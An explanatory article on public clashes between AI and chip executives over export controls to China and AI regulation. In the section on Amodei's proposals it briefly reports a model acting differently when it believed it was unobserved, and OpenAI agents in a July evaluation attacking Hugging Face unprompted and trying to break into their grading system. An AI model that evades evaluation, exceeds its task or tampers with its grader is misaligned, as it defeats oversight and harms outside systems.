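# Public clashes among AI industry leaders over regulation and export controls

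## The companies, the chips and the rules in dispute

Since 2025 the heads of the leading American AI and chip companies have attacked one another in public over whether the United States should sell advanced AI chips to China and whether governments should regulate AI developers by law. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wants tight limits on chip sales to China and some binding rules for developers. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, wants to sell in China and opposes new AI laws. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, and Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist until late 2025, favour models that anyone can download and object to warnings of catastrophe. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI from the White House, has accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win rules that suit it.

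These companies sit at different points in one supply chain, and some of them pay others for what they need.

### What each company sells

Nvidia designs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once. It first built them for PC games. *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (ABC News, 2026) traces the company's turn to AI to 2012, when University of Toronto researchers used Nvidia chips to create AlexNet, a program that learned to recognise what a photo shows. Developers now need vast numbers of such chips to train AI models and run them for users, and only a few companies can manufacture the chips. The industry calls this computing power "compute".

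Nvidia's business is now almost entirely AI. For the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, it reported revenue of $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres. The largest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion of the data-centre revenue, and smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses for the other $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, but nearly every AI developer buys or rents Nvidia chips. Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter assumed no data-centre chip revenue from China.

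Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are frontier developers, companies that build the most capable AI models of their time. Both sell access to closed models, which run on computers the developer controls, so customers send requests over the internet and receive only the answers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), which draws on the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering, puts the company's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.28 billion, about 80% of it from enterprise customers who pay according to use. Anthropic rents its compute from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and has committed to at least $475 billion of future purchases. It is therefore, indirectly, a large customer of the company whose sales to China Amodei wants to restrict.

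Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, so it can give a model away without losing its main income. For years it did so with its Llama family of open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to an input, and an open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. After release, the developer cannot recall the files or see how people use them. Meta usually calls this "open source", though its licences have often carried restrictions that open-source software does not.

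In 2026 Meta released some models openly but kept its best ones closed. In August it released Muse Glimmer, a small open model that runs on a personal computer, along with a long essay by Zuckerberg (ABC News, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model*, 2026). In October it launched a much stronger model, Muse Wonder, through paid access only. Meta would not say whether it would ever open the weights, according to Fried (2026), in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, although its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the company was "still committed to open source." Days later Meta released Muse Spark Open, which Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, ranked as the strongest American open-weight model by some margin, but behind the best Chinese ones. Its licence requires any company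 that earns more than $20 million a month to make a separate agreement with Meta before deploying the model.

Some in the industry had hoped for "pacing", a deliberate slowing of the growth of AI capabilities by agreement among companies or by government action. Forlini (2026), in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*, argued that the October launch had ended that hope by adding a new frontier competitor under Zuckerberg, since such an agreement fails if one party stays out.

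### How chip export controls work

Export controls bar companies from selling certain goods abroad or require them to get a government licence first. US controls on AI chips are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers "dual-use" goods, those with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. It keeps a list of controlled goods and a separate list of foreign companies and people, called the Entity List. Exporters need a licence to ship controlled goods to anyone on the Entity List. The rules also cover many goods that foreign factories make with American technology. Otherwise they would not apply to most of Nvidia's output, which comes from factories in Taiwan.

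The strictness of a licence requirement depends on how officials review applications. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse applications by default, and the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) notes that some lawyers regard this as effectively a ban. Under "case-by-case" review, they judge each application on its merits, and a company that meets the conditions has a real chance of approval.

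BIS decides which chips need a licence based mainly on their performance. Its central measure, total processing performance, is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip though not its most advanced, does roughly 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, scores about 2,400. BIS has also used measures of how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, how fast it reads its own memory, and how much processing power it has for its area.

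A threshold like this encourages chipmakers to design products that fall just below it. When BIS restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips in October 2022, Nvidia produced the A800 and H800 for Chinese buyers. It cut the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). This slows the training of large models, which requires thousands of chips to constantly exchange results, but each chip is still powerful on its own. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. BIS extended the restrictions to these chips a year later. Nvidia then produced the H20, which has much less processing power but keeps fast memory, making it better suited to running a finished model than to training a new one.

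Nvidia was trying to keep a market it had dominated. *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips* (Dyos, 2025) reports Huang's estimate that the company's share of the Chinese AI chip market fell from 95% to 50% after President Biden took office in 2021.

### The chip rules from 2022 to the H200

The Biden administration's rules of October 2022 covered much more than finished chips. According to *Where the Chips Fall*, by the think tank CSIS, the United States blocked China's access to the advanced chips, then to the software and machinery needed to make them, and finally to the components needed to build the machinery. The October 2023 update extended the controls to the A800 and H800 and required licences for some sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory AI chips depend on, and put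 another 140 Chinese and China-linked entities on the Entity List.

Chinese companies could still buy or rent the chips through third countries. The AI Diffusion rule, which BIS issued on 15 January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration, tried to stop this by extending licensing to the whole world. It sorted countries into three tiers:

| Tier | Countries | Treatment under the AI Diffusion rule |
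|---|---|---|
| I | The United States and 18 close partners | No licence needed |
| II | Most of the world | Sales to approved data centres, with a ceiling on total computing power |
| III | China, Russia, North Korea and others | Presumption of denial |

The rule also controlled the export of model weights for the first time, but only for closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of it.

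The new administration had by then tightened the rules on China itself. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence (Caixin Global, 2025), and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge on stock it could no longer sell freely. In August BIS approved sales of the H20 and a comparable chip from Nvidia's rival AMD, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. But Chinese regulators resisted, raising security concerns about the H20.

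In December 2025 Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the US government received a 25% cut. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026. Under the rule, the bureau reviews license applications for chips sold to China and Macau case by case, rather than presuming denial, if the chip's total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 meets both limits. The exporter must show that American customers will face no delay, and shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen its own users, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips in the United States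 before export. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, justified the change in a bureau press release by saying that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

The laboratory test also lets the government collect its money. Chips from Taiwan must enter the United States for testing, and the government charges a 25% import tariff when they arrive. Chips for American data centres and most other domestic uses are exempt, so the tariff seems to fall mainly, perhaps only, on chips bound for China. The Congressional Research Service considers the arrangement legally doubtful. The 2018 act forbids fees connected with export licences and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, though it is unclear who would have standing to sue. In November 2026, amid a scandal over smuggled chips, Nvidia itself stopped shipping the H200 to China, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang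 has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

### The dispute over domestic law

The domestic dispute is over who should regulate AI developers and how heavily. Congress has passed no general law on frontier models, but some states have passed their own. California enacted the best-known one in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York followed with a similar law that December.

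Many AI companies and investors would rather have one national standard, or none, than a different law in each state. They favor preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject. The first serious attempt came in 2025, when Republicans wrote a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into Trump's budget bill. Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* reports that Amodei called the ban "too blunt" and urged the White House to drop it. Congress passed the bill without it. In December 2025, Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so supporters of preemption kept pressing Congress for a statute.

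Industry leaders also disagree about what a federal law should require. Under a testing regime, government evaluators examine a new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Testing can be voluntary, and even a compulsory test need not give the government power to stop a release. Under a licensing regime, a developer may not release a model until an agency approves it. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for a licensing agency.

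Opponents often call such proposals regulatory capture, meaning that the rules would serve the companies they govern, often by burdening smaller rivals. For example, a law that required every developer to employ a team of testers and lawyers would cost little relative to the budget of a company with billions in revenue, but it could put a start-up out of business. Open-weight developers also worry about being held responsible for what users later do with a model, because they cannot control it after releasing the weights.

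In October 2025 Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, published an essay that described AI as "a real and mysterious creature" and criticised those who play down its dangers. A day later Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was pursuing a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed the company for the wave of state AI laws.

### Ten public clashes, May 2025 to December 2026

The last entry comes from the hearing on export controls documented in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

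| Date | Clash | Occasion or report |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2025 | Huang calls US export control "a failure". | Dyos |
| June 2025 | Amodei opposes the proposed ten-year bar on state AI laws. | Quartz |
| June 2025 | Huang says he disagrees with almost everything Amodei says about AI. | VivaTech conference, Paris |
| October 2025 | Sacks accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture through fear. | Quartz |
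| November 2025 | LeCun accuses Anthropic of scaring people so that regulation will kill off open models. | Post on X |
| January 2026 | Amodei likens selling the H200 to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. | World Economic Forum, Davos |
| 10 August 2026 | Zuckerberg warns against control of advanced AI by a few companies or governments. | ABC News |
| October 2026 | Meta launches Muse Wonder, with Zuckerberg as the holdout against pacing. | Forlini |
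| 1 December 2026 | Huang tells House members that a ban on chip sales would push China to build up its own industry. | ABC News |
| 3 December 2026 | Senator Elizabeth Warren accuses Huang of risking national security for profit. | Hendrix |

Most of the executives in these exchanges lead companies that stand to gain from the policy they recommend, though they may still believe what they say. The question is how much of their hostility is real conflict over facts or interests, and how much is posturing, meaning that it is staged for investors, recruits or officials and does not guide what the speaker does.

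## Amodei's case for chip controls and binding safety law

Amodei argues that the United States should deny China the chips it needs to build very capable AI, and should also bind its own AI developers by law. The chip controls are meant to buy time, and the laws are meant to make companies use that time well. He has made this case in long essays on his own website. *The Adolescence of Technology* came out on 26 January 2026, the Monday after the Davos meeting, and runs to 20,000 words (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). *Policy on the AI Exponential* followed in June and *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September, with a sequel at the end of November.

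### Why Amodei would deny China chips

Amodei's argument begins with a forecast of "powerful AI", a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. The computers that trained it could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a human. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In January Amodei thought such a model might be only one or two years away and would very probably arrive within a few. One reason was the "scaling laws", the observation that models improve predictably with more compute and training. The other was that AI already wrote much of Anthropic's code, so each generation of models was helping to build the next.

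That feedback also supports Amodei's claim that a lead in AI would last. If AI does the research, the country with the best AI improves fastest and its rivals fall further behind. A government far enough ahead could command swarms of autonomous drones, or read a whole population's messages and pick out the disloyal. A rival could defend itself only with AI of similar strength. Amodei doubts that even nuclear weapons would reliably deter such a government, because its AI might locate submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. In June he compared a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind to Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. China worries him most because it combines strong AI with an autocratic government and a working surveillance state, though his list of possible abusers also includes democratic governments and AI companies.

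Much of the argument depends on this step, which is also the hardest to check. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". It is unclear which capabilities China would have to lead in, by how much and for how long, or why manufacturing, energy and alliances would stop mattering. Amodei's June essay partly addresses the last point. In a virtual country of 100 million geniuses, ten million could work on drone manufacture and another ten million on weapons research, so AI would add to the older sources of strength. But factories take time to build, and a lead of a few months might disappear before they produced anything.

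Chips matter to Amodei's argument because the United States can withhold them. He calls chips and the tools for making them the "single greatest bottleneck" to powerful AI. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate on Anthropic's behalf that access to them was the most significant factor within American control that could let China close the gap. In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic attributed the democracies' lead in compute partly to export controls. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage over China at about nine to one.

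Amodei believes China is several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, and that powerful AI will probably arrive within those years. American chip sales would therefore relieve China's shortage when it mattered most. In June he proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely among its members and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join if they met its standards.

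Much of Amodei's case for chip controls depends on when powerful AI arrives. He concedes in a footnote that controls can slow China by a few years at most, because it will eventually make its own chips. If powerful AI were fifteen years away, China might have all the chips it needed before the decisive period began. In another footnote, he says he would oppose sales even then, because China is determined to build its own chip industry anyway and selling it chips would only help it in the meantime. This assumes that American sales do little to slow the Chinese industry, which Huang disputes. Amodei also wrote in January that chip controls "appear to mostly just work", but the smuggling scandal in November has made that judgement harder to defend.

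### The comparison with North Korea

At Davos, Amodei likened selling the H200 to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He extended the analogy in the essay that followed, where the seller brags that Boeing made the missile casings and that the United States is therefore "winning". Amodei was attacking the idea that America wins by spreading its technology around the world. Kessler of BIS had made a similar argument for the H200 rule that month.

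The comparison works well against that idea. An American label does not limit what a buyer does with the product, and a seller who counts only market share ignores the strength the buyer gains. The seller also cannot take the goods back if relations worsen. The comparison still holds if China already makes its own AI chips, because North Korea makes its own warheads and few people would treat that as a reason to sell it better ones.

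The nuclear comparison fits chips less well. A warhead is a finished weapon that can destroy a city by itself, while a chip is a general-purpose component that a Chinese company might use to recommend videos or to train a model that finds flaws in software. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, along with engineers and a lot of electricity, so the danger depends on how many chips China gets and how good they are. Capping performance and volume, as the January 2026 rule does, is therefore at least a coherent policy for chips, though it would not be for warheads, even if Amodei is right that the United States should sell China no chips.

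Another difference is that the danger from powerful AI in Chinese hands is a forecast, while the danger from a warhead is known. In June Amodei compared current AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, and wrote that the most powerful systems might later resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials". The two comparisons are compatible because the June one concerns models already on sale and the January one concerns what a government might do with a large stock of chips in a few years. Still, a centrifuge for enriching uranium would have been a closer match than a bomb. It has civilian and military uses, it becomes dangerous in quantity, and governments restrict its sale years before the buyer has a weapon.

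### From transparency to blocking releases

Amodei's argument for domestic law starts from competition between AI companies. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that detect and block model output that would help someone make a biological weapon. On some of its models, they make up close to 5% of the cost of answering users. No law required companies to keep such filters, and some had never installed them. Amodei described a possible prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would be safer if all of them paid for filters, but each could save money by removing its own. A company that did so would keep the savings, while a biological attack would mostly harm people outside the company.

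He makes the same argument about research into keeping models under human control. Companies give it less attention as competition intensifies, and one careless company can endanger everyone even if the others are careful. He concludes that "the only solution is legislation".

His January proposals were nevertheless modest. Anthropic had supported the transparency laws in California and New York, which exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei thought a stricter law would be premature because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take. Legislators might impose tests that wasted time without making anyone safer, and the backlash would discredit later laws. He wrote that Anthropic had made this mistake with its own voluntary safety policy, drawing lines that seemed important in advance but turned out to be silly. He also allowed that those who doubted the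 risks might be right, which was a reason not to impose heavy burdens on them without better evidence, which disclosure would help provide.

By June, Amodei thought the evidence justified regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees aircraft safety in the US. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose cybersecurity abilities, he wrote, showed that such models could disrupt finance and critical infrastructure. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a set amount of compute. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could bring about the other dangers sooner. The government could block a model's release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk, but only for those four dangers. The law would also need safeguards against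 political favouritism.

This is close to licensing, except that the government would have to find an unacceptable risk before it could stop a model.

The proposal has a weakness that Amodei had pointed out in January. During safety tests before its release, Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers altered a test model internally so that it believed nobody was evaluating it, it behaved worse. A model might therefore pass an official test and behave differently in use. Amodei's next proposal included inspectors who could also see how a company trained its models, which would give them more evidence.

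### The September plan

In September Amodei asked for pacing, meaning that companies would take enough time to make each model safe and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He was not asking for a halt to training.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build its successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was an incident in July. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to, and tried to break into the system that graded their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He warned other companies against treating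 this as OpenAI's problem alone, since milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

Amodei had seen little sense in earlier calls for a pause, which go back to 2023, because the models of that period were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so companies could not have used the time well. Studying them to learn how to control stronger ones would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he thinks an extra year or two of that work could greatly reduce the danger.

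The plan has three parts, which Amodei says need not come strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and called on governments to require it of other companies. The evaluators may publish what they find, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.
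2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competition law could treat such an agreement as collusion, so the companies would need an antitrust waiver, legal permission to coordinate.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones as far as possible, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking whether the other side complies.

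Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, responded favourably. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible federal law to put much of this into effect. The law would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, provide for pacing, and set a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Parekh reported in December that Anthropic already applies a version of the speed limit internally.

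### Racing China while slowing down

In January, Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if every company in the democracies slowed down, by agreement or by law, authoritarian states would carry on. The second part of the September plan is an agreement of that kind.

Amodei reconciles chip controls with a slowdown by arguing that the United States could use part of its lead over China to work on safety. In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he accepted that China would jump ahead if the United States simply slowed down, and proposed export controls to create a margin. He suggested that a country two years ahead could perhaps spend six months of its lead on safety. The January essay likewise describes a "buffer" that democracies could use to build AI more carefully while staying ahead. On this reasoning, selling chips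 to China leaves less time for caution.

The reasoning is consistent, but it works only if the lead is longer than the slowdown. In 2025 Amodei spoke of six months, and by September he wanted a year or two. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that AI development would have to slow for many years to make the risk very small, and that the American lead is far shorter than that. He therefore thinks an international agreement is probably necessary, and would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious.

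Parrack is more hopeful because he measures the lead in compute. The side with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once, and this advantage grows as AI takes over more of the work. Pacing might then slow the United States little or not at all overall. But his estimate depends on the United States keeping its advantage in chips, and he lists the failure of export controls among the main objections to it.

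An American slowdown could also slow China down. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to steal or to distil, which means training a model on another model's answers. That would extend Amodei's buffer, though nobody knows by how much. Others reject the trade-off altogether, as Leavy (2026) does in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

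The third part of the plan is harder to reconcile with chip controls. In November Amodei described it as coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". China would have to cooperate on safety with a country trying to keep it behind. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use the threat of throttling to get a mutual deal. Chip controls could give the United States leverage, but only if it were willing to relax them in return. Amodei had written in January that he was sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, except possibly on biological weapons.

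More fundamentally, Bauschard asks why we should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength. Amodei answers that careful developers can make the risks very small, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. The complaint matters for both halves of Amodei's case, because if nobody can build powerful AI safely, building it before China does is no protection, and a year or two of extra research will not be enough.

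### When the leader asks to set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, objects to who is making the proposal, though he believes that Amodei is sincere. Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public when he published the plan. Amodei, Karpf writes, is "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would make its rivals adopt testing and auditing that it already does. He also argues that Anthropic could revise the proposals whenever they got in its way.

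Karpf is especially doubtful about the embedded evaluators. Amodei had cited as a precedent the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but the government requires those supervisors and can punish the bank. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earned a fifth as much for similar work would eventually apply to join the company, and the money to match its salaries would probably have to come from people already invested in it. He thinks the closer precedent is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in scandal.

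Amodei's June proposal would let the government block any company's model, including Anthropic's, and in September he asked governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory for other frontier companies. Karpf therefore goes too far when he says that Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself. The law Amodei outlined in November could supply the compulsion that Karpf finds missing. But requiring evaluators would not settle who pays them, and until Congress passes such a law, Anthropic can withdraw the access it has granted.

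Karpf's argument about Anthropic's position in the race is stronger. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every company could advance only at a fixed rate, the leader would stay ahead. A legal ceiling on capability would instead let rivals catch up while the leader waited. The September plan describes limits on the rate, which would favor the leader. A leader who sincerely feared that AI was improving too fast to control might ask for the same limits, so the request alone is weak evidence of Amodei's motives.

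## Huang's case for selling chips to China and passing no new AI laws

Huang disagrees with Amodei about both export controls and regulation. He wants Nvidia to compete for Chinese customers, and in September 2026 he said that AI needed no new laws. Amodei expects a few extremely capable models to determine which countries hold power, so he worries about who builds them first, whereas Huang compares AI to electricity. In CSIS's *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), the transcript of a December event, he says that Britain invented electricity but the United States applied it faster and more broadly, and that whoever applies AI "first and most" will win. On this view, how many people use AI, and on whose chips, matters more than a few months' lead in the best model.

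### What China already has

At the same event Huang divided the AI industry into five layers: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. He thought the United States was generations ahead in chips and about six months ahead in frontier models. But China had twice as much energy, built data centres much faster and led in open models. He also believed the Chinese public was far more favourable to AI.

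Huang set out the argument in *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 interview in which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed him on China for more than half an hour. Anthropic had just announced Claude Mythos Preview, and Patel asked whether a Chinese model with the same hacking abilities would threaten the United States. Huang replied that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of fairly ordinary compute, which China had in abundance. He said China makes 60% of the world's mainstream chips and has half of the world's AI researchers.

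Chinese AI chips are worse than Nvidia's, partly because export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. Patel put Huawei's 910C at a third to a half of an H200. Huang answered that Chinese companies use more of them. Developers can split AI work among many chips, and older chips mainly need more electricity for the same result, which matters less in a country with surplus power. He said China even had empty data centres with the power connected.

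He also argued that better transistors now contribute less than better algorithms and system design. Nvidia's Blackwell chips came three years after Hopper, the generation that includes the H200. Huang said better transistors accounted for an improvement of about 75%, but put the overall improvement at fifty times.

Patel accepted that China could eventually train a model like Mythos, but he worried about the effect of each additional chip. He argued that more compute would let China train a better model sooner and run more copies of it, and that a million AI hackers are more dangerous than a thousand. He cited estimates that China could produce only about a tenth as much computing power as the United States had, and noted that leaders of Chinese AI companies complain of a shortage.

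Huang said China had already passed the threshold of compute needed for the dangers Patel described, so withholding more would not prevent them. That would be a good answer if the danger levelled off once a country could build one such model, but Amodei expects models to become more dangerous as compute grows. Huang also told Patel that the United States had 100 times as much compute as anywhere else. If that is even roughly right, China's supply is small by American standards, and extra chips could make a considerable difference.

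### A protected market for Huawei

Huang argues that China has enough chips, and also that a ban does lasting damage to the United States because it gives Huawei the Chinese market to itself.

Huang argues that developers prefer widely used chips because their programs will run in more places. They write programs for Nvidia's chips using CUDA, a platform the company released in 2007. If Chinese developers cannot buy Nvidia chips, he expects them to write for Huawei's instead. Huawei will earn the money to improve its chips, and Chinese developers will adapt their open-weight models to them. Companies in India, Africa or the Middle East that download those models will find that they run best on Chinese hardware. Huang told Patel it would be a "horrible outcome" for the United States if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei first.

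Huang cites 5G, the current generation of mobile networks, as a precedent. He says American policy was supposed to isolate Huawei in China, but left it with a billion phone users to itself. In his account, Huawei used that market to grow, then exported its equipment to the countries in China's Belt and Road programme. He thinks the same thing is starting in chips. In December 2025 he said that China's semiconductor industry was doubling every year while the rest of the world's grew by 20 to 30%. At those rates, an industry a tenth the size of its rivals would catch up in about five years, though few industries double five years in a row.

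Patel doubted that selling to China would prevent any of this. Tesla and Apple sold excellent electric cars and phones there, and Chinese companies still came to dominate both businesses. Huang replied that drivers can change brands easily, while changing a computing platform takes a lot of time and money. Patel pointed out that Anthropic already runs its models on three kinds of chip, two of them not Nvidia's, and Huang said this took a lot of work. Both points seem right, for different customers. A frontier developer can afford engineers to adapt its software, while a hospital or a small cloud company in Nairobi will probably buy whatever works out of the box.

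Patel also thought Huang seemed to be contradicting himself by saying that Chinese companies would buy Nvidia chips because they were better, and that China would make the same progress without them. Huang answered that people who lack a better choice take the one they have, and that Nvidia's chips were better because they were easier to program. His answer resolves the contradiction only if easier programming adds little to what Chinese developers can achieve. If it saves their engineers months of work, it gives them some of the advantage that the controls are meant to deny them.

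### The limits Huang accepts

Huang supports some limits on what is sold to China. He told CSIS that the government should first keep sensitive technology from adversaries, then make sure that American companies get the best chips before anyone else, and then let Nvidia compete abroad. He told Patel that the newest generation, Vera Rubin, was for the United States, and said that "nobody's advocating all or nothing."

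This is close to the January 2026 rule on the H200. But Huang has opposed making some of these principles law. TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits* describes his lobbying in Washington in December 2025, when lawmakers shelved the GAIN AI Act. That bill would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to countries such as China. The rule itself would have done little harm to a company that already serves Americans first, though the company might reasonably have feared the paperwork and delays.

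Huang also wants American and Chinese researchers to talk to each other and try to agree on what nobody should use AI for. He thinks this is the right response to the danger of AI cyberattacks, and that treating China as an enemy makes those talks harder. Amodei also wants an agreement with China, but he would keep the export controls in place while negotiating.

### What China is worth to Nvidia

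Nvidia would profit directly from the policy Huang recommends. In April 2025 it warned that a licensing decision could lead to charges of up to $5.5 billion on H20 chips, and it eventually booked $4.5 billion for that quarter. Huang has put the Chinese market at $50 billion, which is less than half of Nvidia's revenue for the quarter that ended in October 2026.

In April 2026, Jinju Hong reported in Digital Today that the H200 approval had not yet brought Nvidia meaningful revenue from sales in China, and that the American approval process was slowing those sales. China's resistance is another obstacle. Huang joked in December 2025 that Nvidia might be the first company in history banned by both countries.

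Nvidia's immediate loss may also be smaller than the size of the Chinese market suggests. Huang told Patel that demand for AI chips exceeded what the whole industry could supply, so Nvidia could probably sell much of the capacity meant for China elsewhere. The greater danger to the company is that Huawei becomes a worldwide competitor with its own developers, which is also the danger Huang warns the country about. His commercial interest therefore overlaps almost completely with his argument about the national interest. This gives him a reason to exaggerate, but it does not make the argument wrong.

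Huang made a similar complaint about the other side, asking Patel why one layer of the AI industry should lose an entire market to benefit another layer. He later said that the loss would be "all for the benefit of one company". He may have meant Anthropic, since it competes with Chinese developers that want more chips.

### From "tall tales" to an "outrageous lie"

The quarrel between Nvidia and Anthropic became public in the spring of 2025, as the AI Diffusion rule was about to take effect. On 30 April, Anthropic published a post supporting strong controls and asking for stricter enforcement. It said that smugglers had hidden chips in "prosthetic baby bumps" and alongside live lobsters. *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that an Nvidia spokesperson ridiculed the idea that anyone could smuggle "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" this way, and accused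 Anthropic of manipulating regulators to win in AI. Anthropic replied that national security mattered more than any one company's interest, and that shell companies and smuggling were well documented.

Nvidia responded to the most colourful examples but did not address the shell companies. Huang made the same joke at CSIS in December, saying he would love to see someone smuggle a data-centre GPU that weighed two tons and cost $3 million. But he was describing a whole rack of equipment, and the chips inside are far smaller. A smuggler with false paperwork can also move large goods. In November 2026, during the scandal over smuggled chips, Huang resigned and then got his job back after Trump, by his own account, lobbied the board on his behalf (CBS News, *Trump says he spoke to Nvidia board*, 2026).

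At the VivaTech trade show in Paris on 11 June 2025, a questioner asked Huang about Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level office jobs within five years. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Huang attributed three beliefs to Amodei: that AI is "so scary that only they should do it", that it is too expensive for anyone else to build, and that it is so powerful that everyone will lose their jobs. Huang said that safe development should happen in the open, and "Don't do it in a dark room and tell me it's safe." Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed that only Anthropic could build safe and powerful AI, and that he had called for a transparency standard that would also cover Anthropic.

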